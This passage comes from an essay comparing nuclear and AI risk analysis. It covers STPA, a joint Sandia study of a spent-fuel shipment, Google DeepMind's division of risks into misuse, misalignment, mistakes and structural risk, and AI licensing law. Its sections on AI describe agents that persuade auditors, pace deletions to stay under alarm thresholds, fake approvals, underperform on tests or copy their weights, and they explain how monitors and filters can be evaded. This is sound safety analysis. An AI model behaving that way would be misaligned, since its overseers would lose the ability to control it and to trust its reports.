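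A single office should find it easier to settle a conflict like the one over the gate. But its leaders may favour their own field when they allocate money and staff, a danger the IAEA's 2024 experts described. Lyman sees the closure as a return to complacency about terrorism, but it is too early to tell how well the new arrangement works.

Performance-based rules need experienced specialists more than prescriptive rules do. An inspector can check in a few minutes whether a plant has ten armed responders, but judging whether an analysis has found every achievable target set takes someone who understands both reactors and attackers. This makes the NRC's loss of specialists more serious now. FedScoop reports that the agency has been losing staff faster than normal, and that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

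Outside experts may not fill the gap. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has advised the NRC on reactor safety since 1957 ("safeguards" in its name refers to safety). According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the NRC published a rule in the Federal Register on 17 November 2026 that limits the committee to reviews required by law and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The notice excludes physical security, threat assessment and mock attacks from the committee's reviews, on the grounds that they are unrelated or only marginally related to a facility's safety. The NRC considers the change uncontroversial, so it will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

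Physical security does not seem marginal to safety if a company may do without guards because of a safety analysis. The committee could still examine how a new reactor behaves when its cooling fails. But unless the commissioners asked it to, it would not have to examine whether attackers could disable the features that keep the reactor cool.

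## A method that analyses accidents and attacks together

Under the NRC's proposal, security analysts would reuse some results of accident analysis, such as how long staff have before a release, but they and safety analysts would still start separately. They could start together with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first developed for accidents. Analysts work out which actions by people and machines could be dangerous, and only then consider whether a fault, a mistake or an attacker might cause them.

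### From losses to causes

Fault trees and event trees describe accidents as combinations of failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, argue that these methods miss accidents in which no component has failed. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs carried sensors to detect touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

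In another example, a car rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them all, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. A list of parts that might break would not have included this conflict between the device and ferry travel.

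STPA has four stages, which are easiest to follow with an example. In an imaginary reactor, an automatic controller starts an emergency pump when a gauge shows that the water level is falling.

In the first stage, analysts list losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders would not accept, such as radiation injuring someone. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as fuel without enough cooling water. Reversing that hazard gives the constraint that the fuel must always have enough cooling water.

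In the second stage they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The controller sends the pump commands to start or stop, and the gauge sends the controller the water level. Operators can override the controller, and managers write the operators' procedures.

In the third stage, analysts check each order, or control action, for four ways it could be unsafe. The controller might not start the pump when the fuel needs water. It might start the pump when that does harm, for instance while a technician is repairing it. It might start the pump too late, or stop it too soon.

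In the fourth stage, analysts write causal scenarios to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller might leave the pump off because the gauge has worn out and reads too high, or because a technician calibrated it wrongly.

### Adding deliberate causes

A saboteur could also make the gauge read too high, and the controller would again leave the pump off and the fuel short of water. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, used this kind of overlap to extend the method to attacks. In their version, STPA-Sec, analysts focus on the vulnerable states that threats exploit rather than on the threats themselves. They keep the first three stages the same and add deliberate acts to the causal scenarios in the fourth.

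Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) do not assign probabilities, so they have no reason to drop improbable combinations that saboteurs could arrange, such as two valves opening at once. They can also see that a controller depends on a single gauge without knowing who might tamper with the gauge.

The remedies may still differ, because a second gauge of another type, like the third pump in the earlier example, would do little against a saboteur who could reach it. Leveson (2020) went beyond a shared method and proposed a single definition covering both safety and security. She argued that people can define these words as they like, so they should choose the definition that best helps them solve the problem. By that standard, a shared definition helps in the first three stages, but in the fourth the analysts still have to distinguish a worn gauge from a reading falsified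 by someone who will try again.

### A joint analysis of a spent fuel shipment

*System Theoretic Frameworks for Mitigating Risk Complexity in the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Williams, Osborn and colleagues, 2017) analyses safety, security and safeguards, in the IAEA's sense, together. The work was done at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. It examines a shipment of spent fuel by rail, sea and road through three invented countries. In the scenario analysed, the train derails at a gap in the track, and agents of a state attack it while posing as terrorists. If the attack succeeds, they take fuel for its plutonium, replace it with dummy rods and set off an explosion to disguise the theft.

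The team listed six losses, including death or injury, contamination and failure to meet obligations to the IAEA. They left theft off the list because the harm comes later, when somebody uses the material. The same list therefore covers both a leak at the railway line and a bomb made years later from stolen material.

They used the losses to derive 12 "states of increased risk", their name for hazards in all three fields. They then chose six control actions, two from each field, and analysed each one twice, once within its own field and once jointly.

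| Control action | Field | Dangerous states found separately | States added by joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the cask's location | Safeguards | Inspectors lose track of the fuel's status | Nobody knows the state of the rods inside |
| Tell the IAEA within 48 hours that fuel has left the inventory | Safeguards | Inspectors lose track of the fuel's status; a report is late | Nobody knows the state of the rods inside |
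| Inspect the cask's contents in a sealed facility | Safety | Unplanned release; too much exposure to radiation | Unauthorised access to the cask; train stopped too long; nobody knows the state of the rods |
| Stop accelerating at 55 miles an hour | Safety | Train too fast | Train slower than scheduled |
| Immobilise the rail car | Security | Unauthorised access to the cask or the train; train stopped too long | Too much exposure to radiation |
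| Explain how armed guards hand over responsibility | Security | Unverified handover; train stopped too long | Unauthorised access to the cask; inspectors lose track of the fuel's status |

For each action, the joint analysis found everything the separate analyses had found, and more. Many of the additional findings came from actions taken when they were not needed. For example, inspections are a safety measure, but an unnecessary one stops the train and gives people a chance to get at the cask.

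The separate analyses found 11 states and the joint analysis found 20, counting each state once per action. This count overstates the gain, because five of the nine additions are states that the separate analyses had already found for another action. Across all six actions, the separate analyses found nine of the 12 states and the joint analysis found 11, adding a slow train and uncertainty about the rods. Joint analysis therefore added little to the list of dangers, but it connected more of them to measures from another field, and an interface review has to find those connections.

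Only the joint analysis recorded that a bad handover between guards could let somebody reach the cask. This is entirely a security matter, so the separate security analysis could have found it too, which casts some doubt on the comparison. The same team carried out both analyses, so some of the difference may come from working with a longer list or from thinking about the same action again. A fairer test would give the separate and joint analyses to different teams with equal time.

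The team also left out the fourth stage, in which STPA-Sec adds the attacker, because it thought analysts don't apply that stage consistently or rigorously enough. The study therefore supports joint analysis of what a bad action could lead to, but it did not test whether analysts can explain accidental and deliberate causes together. Williams and colleagues suggested future work on cases in which intention matters more, and acknowledged that using a single invented scenario limits the conclusions.

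Drawing the control structure also revealed conflicts that the separate analyses had missed. After the derailment, several people's responsibilities quickly came into conflict. Inspectors had both safety and safeguards duties, which saves money in a country with few inspectors but may leave them too busy or distracted to do either job well.

The Sandia team tried a second method, dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, which does produce numerical results. An ordinary event tree fixes the order of events beforehand, whereas a dynamic one is built by computer simulations and branches at uncertain events, such as a derailment that could be mild or severe. The team linked a program that calculates radiation doses with one that simulates gunfights, and examined 33,681 branches.

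In the simulations, wreckage and fire around the cask helped the guards by slowing the attackers. Without a delay, the guards won 65 of 72 fights. When wreckage delayed the attackers by 40 seconds, the guards won all 24. Guards who win 65 fights in 72 on average would win 24 in a row about one time in 12, so chance could explain the difference. But the delay also gave the guards about a minute to spare on average, whereas without it they won some fights with only seconds to spare.

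Warning local police about the shipment raised the guards' average chance of winning from 59% to 72%. The team noted that such a warning could leak and help attackers prepare. All of these percentages assume that an attack takes place, so the method still lacks an estimate of how often attacks happen.

Evidence that STPA beats older methods comes mainly from people with a stake in it. Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that fault trees and similar methods found, and many more, in less time and for less money. This claim still needs independent confirmation. The Sandia team did not devise STPA, but its study does not test the claim, because it compared joint STPA with separate STPA, not with fault trees.

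### An AI agent that may work against its monitors

AI developers have less experience with systematic hazard analysis than nuclear companies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no structured method. The paper applies STPA to an imagined AI agent that helps researchers inside an AI company. The agent can change code and use the internet, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The company worries that the agent will leak secret code, so other models and a human auditor check its work.

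Mylius starts with six losses and 18 hazards, then traces one loss and one hazard to a few causal scenarios. In one, staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants its research finished. In another, a bug stops the system from fully clearing the agent's memory between tasks. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

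These causes are commercial pressure, a software fault and a system acting against its owner. One analysis can cover all three without anyone having to classify each as safety or security. None of the four scenarios he works out involves a malicious person, so his example combines accidents with misalignment but omits misuse.

The example of the persuaded auditor also shows where misalignment makes the method harder to apply. In the reactor example, the gauge's readings help the controller choose the right action, and the gauge has no goals of its own. The auditor needs an AI agent's messages to judge its work, but the agent can choose them to influence his judgement. Analysts therefore have to treat every report from the agent as a possible attempt to mislead. The control structure helps them find those reports, since it shows each one as an arrow, but it does not show how persuasive the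 agent is.

One objection to STPA is that it is qualitative, so two teams might reach different results. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. He also rejects the objection that STPA costs too much, citing a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but that estimate was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who wrote up the trial also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

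He suggests that language models could do part of the work, because the method divides it into small, defined tasks. That would lower the cost, but a company that used a model to list the ways that same model might escape control would be relying on a model it did not trust.

He does not claim that STPA is the only systematic method that could find these causes, and he recommends that companies try it on one narrow problem first. An analysis of a real system, with information from its developers, would be better evidence than an analysis of an imagined system.

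### Threats as a kind of hazard

A risk assessment can also include attacks without using STPA throughout. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm, defining safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings and security as protecting the system from outside harm. If someone uses a model to write malicious code and harms a third person, the harm comes from the system, so safety analysts should study it. If the distinction were based on intent, the same case would fall under security.

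Khlaaf says a threat can lead to a hazard or count as a type of hazard. A safety assessment can then include the security team's threat analysis, because an attacker who corrupts a model may cause it to harm people. This is close to unified analysis, but security specialists would still use their own methods.

Khlaaf also objects to using alignment as a measure of safety. A system that does exactly what its developer wants may still harm people if the developer wanted the wrong thing or overlooked a consequence. A licence applicant could not show that a system was safe merely by showing that it followed instructions.

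To keep the assessment manageable, Khlaaf borrows the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system should work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For a general AI model, Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, covering the people involved, the data and the ways into the system. A government would find this hard to apply if it licensed a model before anyone had chosen its uses.

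The framework scores each hazard by multiplying its severity by its probability. But Khlaaf leaves the question of how to determine probability to future research, because learned systems do not fail at random the way worn parts do. Assessors can therefore list threats as hazards more easily than they can score them. Khlaaf also names STPA among the techniques assessors need to analyse harm arising from interactions between parts of a system.

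### Deleted records with three possible causes

Suppose a company lets an AI agent write to its customer database to correct and merge records. One night the agent deletes 50,000 records without authority. The deletion has three possible explanations.

The first is a malicious instruction. A supposed customer sent a message ordering the agent to delete the records, and the agent did so although the sender had no right to give it orders.

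The second is a misunderstanding. An employee asked the agent to clear out old accounts, meaning the test accounts that engineers had created. The agent instead deleted the accounts of customers who had bought nothing for a year.

The third is an unwanted aim. Training rewarded the agent when the number of reported errors fell, and it learned to pursue a low number for its own sake. It now deletes records that cause errors, even when the information it has shows that the company wants to keep them.

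An STPA of this system would start with the loss, which is that the company and its customers no longer have information they need. The hazard is that necessary records are missing and nobody can restore them in time. In the control structure, employees give the agent tasks and the agent sends commands to the database, which returns results. An administrator sets the agent's permissions and keeps backups. A monitoring program watches the commands and can suspend the agent.

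The analysts then examine the command to delete. The agent might delete a record it should keep, or keep one that a customer has a legal right to have erased. It might delete records before the nightly backup has finished, or continue deleting them after an employee has told it to stop. The analysts also examine the monitoring program's orders, since suspending the agent halfway through a merge could leave records incomplete.

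All this work is the same whether the cause is a malicious instruction, a misunderstanding or an unwanted aim. The cause matters when the analysts write causal scenarios and choose measures. The table gives reasoned judgements about this invented case, not test results.

| Measure | Malicious instruction | Misunderstanding | Unwanted aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that do not allow deletion | Strong, unless the attacker finds another account or command | Strong | Strong, unless the agent finds a way round, such as overwriting records with blanks |
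| Backups that the agent cannot alter | Restore the data, but do not stop an attacker from copying it | Restore the data | Restore the data, but the agent may delete it again |
| A user check before each deletion | Useful if the user sees the real command; useless if the user is the attacker | Strong, because the user knows what he meant | Useful if the agent cannot disguise what it is about to do |
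| Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests | Partial, because an attacker can reword the order | Weak, because the request looks legitimate | Weak, because there may be no request to refuse |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | Partial, because an attacker can imitate normal work | Good at noticing a sudden mass deletion | Partial, because the agent may learn what sets off the alarm |

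Permissions and backups work fairly well against all three causes because, like the automatic shutdown at Doel, they do not depend on anyone knowing the cause. But an agent that is not permitted to delete anything cannot carry out a customer's request for erasure, so an employee has to do it.

The user check depends heavily on what the user sees. If the agent writes the summary, an employee might approve "duplicate records merged" without learning that the change will delete customer records. A list taken directly from the database would be harder to falsify, and would help even if the agent had honestly misunderstood. The check must also keep working once it becomes routine, since somebody who approves 200 harmless changes a day may stop reading them.

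Monitoring and backups can fail together. Suppose the alarm sounds at 1,000 deletions an hour and the company keeps backups for 30 days. If the agent deletes all 50,000 records in a minute through a misunderstanding, the alarm sounds too late to stop it, but the administrator can restore the records the next morning. An attacker who knows the limit could have the agent delete 900 an hour and finish in a little over two days without setting off the alarm. If nobody needed those records for a month, the last backup containing them would be gone. An agent with an unwanted aim might also delete records slowly if training had penalised it whenever the alarm sounded.

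This combination would look excellent in a test that covered only misunderstandings. A regulator would need separate tests for attackers and for unwanted aims, even if the applicant had analysed all three causes together. Testing for unwanted aims is particularly difficult because an agent told to pursue such an aim may not behave like an agent that acquired it in training.

### Likelihood and the attacker's abilities

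An STPA can end with a long list of things that could go wrong. Mylius lists at least 24 control actions for one agent inside one company. Analysts consider four kinds of unsafe action for each, which makes at least 96 questions before anyone writes a causal scenario. He sensibly suggests starting with the worst losses, but many scenarios may lead to the same loss.

STPA identifies both misunderstandings and malicious instructions as possible causes of deletions, but a company with a limited budget also has to know which is more likely. Suppose it can afford either a better user check, which would stop nine in ten misunderstandings, or a filter, which would stop nine in ten malicious instructions. If deletions from either cause do equal damage, it should buy the filter only if it expects malicious instructions to cause them more often. The company can count past misunderstandings, but past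 attacks are a poor guide to what attackers will try once they know about the agent.

The method is equally silent about the attacker's abilities. Suppose the filter stops 99 of every 100 wordings of a malicious order, and each attempt is independent. Somebody who tries once has a 1% chance of success. Somebody who can try 300 wordings without attracting attention has a chance of

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

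Both attackers fit the same causal scenario, "the filter does not recognise the order", but the filter is a good defence against one and almost no defence against the other. Nuclear regulators deal with this by defining a design basis threat. An AI regulator that used STPA would need a similar definition, which could specify the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge of the filter and any help from employees.

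For misalignment, the relevant abilities are the model's own, and they change when the developer replaces it. A new version may be better at persuading an auditor or at finding commands that the administrator forgot to block. The diagram of the control structure would stay the same, although the protections might no longer be adequate. A licence that relied on such an analysis would need to state which abilities the analysts assumed and require new tests when a model exceeded them.

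Other methods can fill some of these gaps. *SAFE and Secure* describes a hazard analysis that includes an explicit model of the adversary and separates the immediate effect of an error from its cause. Analysts can then treat a false reading as one effect and record what an attacker would need to produce it. Williams and colleagues suggested combining STPA with dynamic probabilistic assessment, with STPA supplying the scenarios and simulations helping to rank them. For the database, the company could simulate attacks to estimate how often an attacker with 300 attempts gets past the filter, but it would still have to decide whether to prepare for 300 attempts or 30,000.

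## Google DeepMind's division of AI risks by who intends the harm

In the example of the deleted customer records, analysts could ignore the cause until they had to choose protections. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, considers the cause from the start because it wants to group risks that need similar remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, mainly according to who intends the harm.

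Shah and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider only severe harm, meaning harm large enough to damage humanity significantly. Human extinction clearly counts, but a self-driving car crash does not, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. They leave the exact threshold to society, so a government using their scheme would still need its own criterion for unacceptable harm.

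### Four risks and who intends them

| Risk | Who intends harm | Example | General remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure | Keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them |
| Misalignment | The AI system | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Train the system to pursue the intended goal, and limit the damage if training fails |
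| Mistake | Nobody | A system running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing |
| Structural risk | No single person or system | Rival companies all cut back on testing because the others do | New norms or institutions |

The first three examples come from Shah and colleagues. They use "know" very broadly, so misalignment in their sense does not require malice. A model counts as knowing that it acts against its developer's wishes even if it learned a bias that works like an instinct, or if training taught it to believe sincerely that the developer is wrong.

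Shah and colleagues count the AI system itself as a possible adversary, so misalignment gets its own category. Dividing risks only by whether a human intends the harm would put the system that rewrites its tests in the same category as faulty pumps.

The categories still overlap. A model that knowingly helps a hacker against its developer's wishes fits the short definitions of both misalignment and misuse. Both definitions also refer to harm that the developer did not want, and a company that deliberately used its own model to harm people would not fit any of the four categories. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and do not cover everything. A company planning its own research can reasonably leave out harm that it might intend itself, but a licensing authority has to consider such harm because its applicants are developers. Nuclear regulators already count a plant's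 own staff among its possible attackers.

### Why the remedies differ, and which ones recur

A malicious user needs access to a capable model, so Google DeepMind tests whether a model is capable enough to help someone cause severe harm. If it is, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for misuse, restricts risky abilities to vetted users and protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. Testers then try to defeat these protections. Real attackers may try harder, so the company can give the testers an advantage by telling them how the protections work or by weakening the protections for the test.

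Vetting users does little when the model itself is the source of the harm. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goal, which requires people to judge its work even when it is more capable than they are. In case this fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A power plant has to treat its employees in much the same way after a case like Doel.

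Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering can deal with them. They argue that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They concede that such harm is so unlikely partly because they set a high bar for what counts as severe. Their argument is weaker for a model that runs in thousands of places at once. People tend to make different mistakes at different times, but identical copies of a model may all make the same one, like identical pumps with the same faulty part.

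They leave structural risks out too, because these often need a response from society that no developer can provide alone.

Several remedies appear under both misuse and misalignment, including monitoring, limits on access, protection of the weights and adversarial testing. The argument that a model is not capable of causing severe harm also covers both risks, because it applies whether a user or the model intends the harm. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop working for misalignment.

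A remedy for misuse and a remedy for misalignment can share a name but need different evidence. Monitoring for misuse looks for suspicious users, while monitoring for misalignment looks for suspicious behaviour by the model. If another AI system does the monitoring, it may also be misaligned and fail to report what it detects. A licence condition that required only "monitoring" would not address this problem.

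Some remedies for one risk may also increase another. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, as Shah and colleagues note, but it can also do more for a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. One reason is that a model that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to do harm. They add that some approaches to alignment would, in principle, not increase misuse. But a company that analysed misalignment alone would have no reason to prefer those approaches. It would need a rule like the NRC's interface rule, requiring it to check each new measure for its effects on the other risks.

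### How Google applies the division

Google's safety framework sets out what the company does when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The first version, from May 2024, sorted risks by subject into autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. By February 2025, the framework divided risks into misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The framework therefore divided risks by intent two months before Shah and colleagues published their paper.

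Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has one section on misuse and another on machine learning research and misalignment. The misuse section covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other section covers models that could greatly speed up AI development, or that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could undermine human control. The framework has no section on mistakes, and it mentions structural risks only as one of the risks, along with misuse and misalignment, that faster AI research could make worse. It therefore divides risks by intent less strictly than the paper does.

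Google recommends the same kind of security for both sections, because protecting the weights stops thieves from taking the model and stops the model from copying itself elsewhere. Other measures depend on where the harm could start. For misuse, Google requires a review before a model goes to outside users, and it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to manage the risk from its own employees. For machine learning research and misalignment, it also requires a review before high-risk use inside the company. A law that required a licence only for public release would apply at the point of the first review but would not cover this internal use.

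Google also considers other companies' models when it assesses misuse risk. If a similar model with weaker protections is already public, releasing another may add little risk, since attackers can use the first one. Google does not list this factor for misalignment, which makes sense because a rival's misaligned model does not make Google's own any safer. The misuse reasoning is sound for a single company, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest. A licensing authority could prevent this within its own country by holding every applicant to the same standard.

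Anthropic and OpenAI have similar frameworks, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, listed them among twelve companies with such policies. Google describes the common core of these documents as capability levels, tests to detect when a model reaches them, and plans for responding. A capability level does not determine whom a developer has to defend against, because skill at finding software flaws could help a hacker or help a misaligned model escape the computer it runs on.

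Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the framework, with separate chapters on misuse and loss of control. But the part about chemical and biological weapons includes a section on whether the model recognised tests and underperformed on purpose. A model that did so could appear too weak to help a terrorist. The misuse assessment therefore depends on a finding about misalignment, and experts who worked only on weapons might not think to check it.

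Licensing would also change who decides when the remaining risk is acceptable. Google currently decides this itself, and the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Harm without a single culprit

Before Google DeepMind's paper, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. Earlier steps may offer better chances to prevent the harm.

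One of their examples is the First World War. Some historians think that interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which made war more likely. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might create a similar risk by helping countries find each other's hidden nuclear missiles, which could give even a peaceful government a reason to strike first in a crisis.

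Their other main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the braking system off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

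Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 paper, which gives structural risk its own category. But that category covers only harm that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented. The Uber crash does not qualify, because leaving automatic braking on would have prevented it. It is also not a typical AI mistake, since the car detected the victim. The scheme has no obvious place for engineers who knowingly accept a danger under pressure from their employer.

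The best reply to Zwetsloot and Dafoe is that a licence application can only cover what the applicant controls. A company can't show that its model will leave the nuclear balance undisturbed, but it can show who has the authority to switch off a protection and what happens when that person is under pressure to release the model. A regulator could require this without settling whether the cause of any harm is "structural". Licensing also changes incentives, because a company loses less by testing carefully if its competitors have to do the same. This works less well between countries because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, no common authority can enforce the rules.

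### Careless developers and the word "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the division for a different reason. In a LessWrong forum post on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that calling a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built the technology. He thinks many of them should have known better, and some almost certainly did. He added in the discussion below the post that a known side effect is not an accident.

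Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2025 paper, replied that "accident" often does imply blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody had done wrong, and Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame in its report.

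Byrnes also defended the distinction itself. He argued that newcomers often assume warnings about AI killing everyone are about somebody who wants that to happen, and that they need a way to understand that AI could do it against its makers' wishes. Krueger accepted that the distinction had been a useful simplification in earlier work, and suggested that "unintentional" would usually be a better word.

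Defining an accident as harm that nobody intended answers much of his objection, because a regulator can class an event as an accident and still punish the company for negligence. But the labels may affect liability. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, write that an American company with no protections could be liable for harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice and a user got past its protections anyway, a court might find that the user's act had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. A careless company would therefore have a reason to call an event misuse, so a regulator should ask what the company could have foreseen before deciding which category applies.

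Krueger's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that dividing risks by what goes wrong with a system assumes somebody will build it, when people could also agree not to develop a dangerous technology. A hazard analysis can list protections for a given system, but the licensing authority is responsible for refusing permission when those protections are not good enough.

### A careless developer, a thief and a misaligned model

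Sometimes all three contribute to the same harm. For example, a company might let an AI agent pay its invoices. To meet a launch date, managers leave out a separate check on large payments. A thief sends a false invoice. The agent, which was rewarded in training for finishing tasks quickly, fakes a manager's approval and pays it. The thief intended the theft, the agent used means that nobody wanted, and the managers were careless. If any one of these had been absent, the company would not have lost the money.

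Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. They advise using the remedies for each risk involved, and leave remedies specific to combinations for future work. Their advice is often enough, since one working remedy can prevent the harm. Here, the missing check on large payments would have stopped the theft whatever the thief and the agent did.

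Analysing the risks separately is less reliable when one cause changes the strength of a protection against another. Suppose a filter misses one false invoice in ten, and an AI agent invents an approval for one invoice in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one successful theft for every 1,000 false invoices. But the thief may discover that the agent invents approvals half the time when an invoice says "urgent". One false invoice in 20 then succeeds, 50 times as many.

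Separate teams could easily miss this. The misuse team may rely on the manager's approval to catch whatever the filter misses. The misalignment team may notice invented approvals only on genuine invoices, where the company loses little. To find the weakness, somebody has to test the agent with invoices from a person trying to exploit its habit of inventing approvals.

Rob Bensinger, who also replied to Krueger, suggested counting mixed cases as accidents. If somebody uses an AI system he cannot control to try to become a dictator, his aim does not affect the result. That is reasonable for a system entirely beyond human control, but the thief got what he wanted, and his choice of words made the agent more dangerous.

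### What two proposals for joining safety and security would unify

Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages AI risks to cover both safety and security explicitly. If a regulation mentions only "AI safety", its supporters may think that includes attacks while officials think it does not. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration already had rules on managing safety risks in medical devices, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. One AI developer's technical report from 2023 used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses referred to attacks on AI.

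Translation makes the confusion worse because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security. During past nuclear cooperation, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, which could reveal its weaknesses. Countries negotiating an agreement on "AI safety" would have to say whether they meant attacks as well.

Qi and colleagues explain the difference in method mathematically. Safety researchers usually try to reduce average harm in the situations a system is likely to meet, while security researchers try to reduce the worst harm an attacker can cause. If $L(\theta,x)$ is the harm done by a system with design $\theta$ in situation $x$, their aims are

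$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[L(\theta,x)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\;\max_{x\in A}\; L(\theta,x)$$

where $D$ describes how often ordinary situations occur and $A$ is the set of situations an attacker can create.

One design may not achieve both aims. Developers can train a model on examples of attacks, which makes it harder to fool but often less accurate in normal use. Say this training cuts the success rate of attacks from 60% to 20% but raises ordinary errors from 5% to 8% (invented figures), and that every failure does equal harm. If a share $q$ of all inputs are attacks, the training reduces total harm only when

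$$0.40\,q>0.03\,(1-q)$$

that is, when attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs. As with the barrier that delayed firefighters, nobody knows in advance how common attacks will be.

A determined forger can remove invisible marks from AI-generated text, so the marks fail as security, but they still help ordinary readers recognise text that nobody has tried to disguise. Qi and colleagues therefore want each measure evaluated separately with and without an attacker. They would require one risk management programme to cover both accidents and attacks, and would have the people in charge weigh conflicts between measures, but they would keep the methods of analysis separate.

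Lin and colleagues would separate safety and security more in some respects and combine them more in others. They want separate definitions, research programmes and technical tools, and they see a place for separate regulations, with safety rules on testing before release and security rules on cyber defence and responding to attacks. Within a company, they would have common risk management standards and mixed teams that design for safety and security from the start. The same adversarial testing would look for accidental failures and openings for attackers. Live monitoring would also cover both, and the company would have one process for responding to incidents.

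A shared incident process seems especially useful, because staff who find a damaged database may not know for days whether an attacker was involved. Shared testing needs more caution, since a team that spends its time devising attacks may neglect ordinary users' routine requests. The team would still need separate targets for attacks and ordinary use.

Both proposals treat a misaligned model as a safety problem, although Qi and colleagues say that safety work increasingly has to consider adversaries. Google DeepMind, however, takes many of its protections against a misaligned model from computer security. A government with separate safety and security offices that assigned misalignment to the safety office would also have to send security specialists there.

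## AI laws and licensing bills that cover misuse and loss of control

Google itself decides how to divide up AI risks and when a risk is low enough. The European Union and three American states have begun to regulate these decisions. Their rules cover misuse and loss of control together, but leave most of the judgement about acceptable risk to the company. None of them requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

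### One model under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come specifically from the abilities of such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security that sets out how a provider can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a provider has complied with the Act. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

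A company that has signed the Code might want to release a new model that can provide detailed information about viruses, find flaws in software and work on a computer for hours without help.

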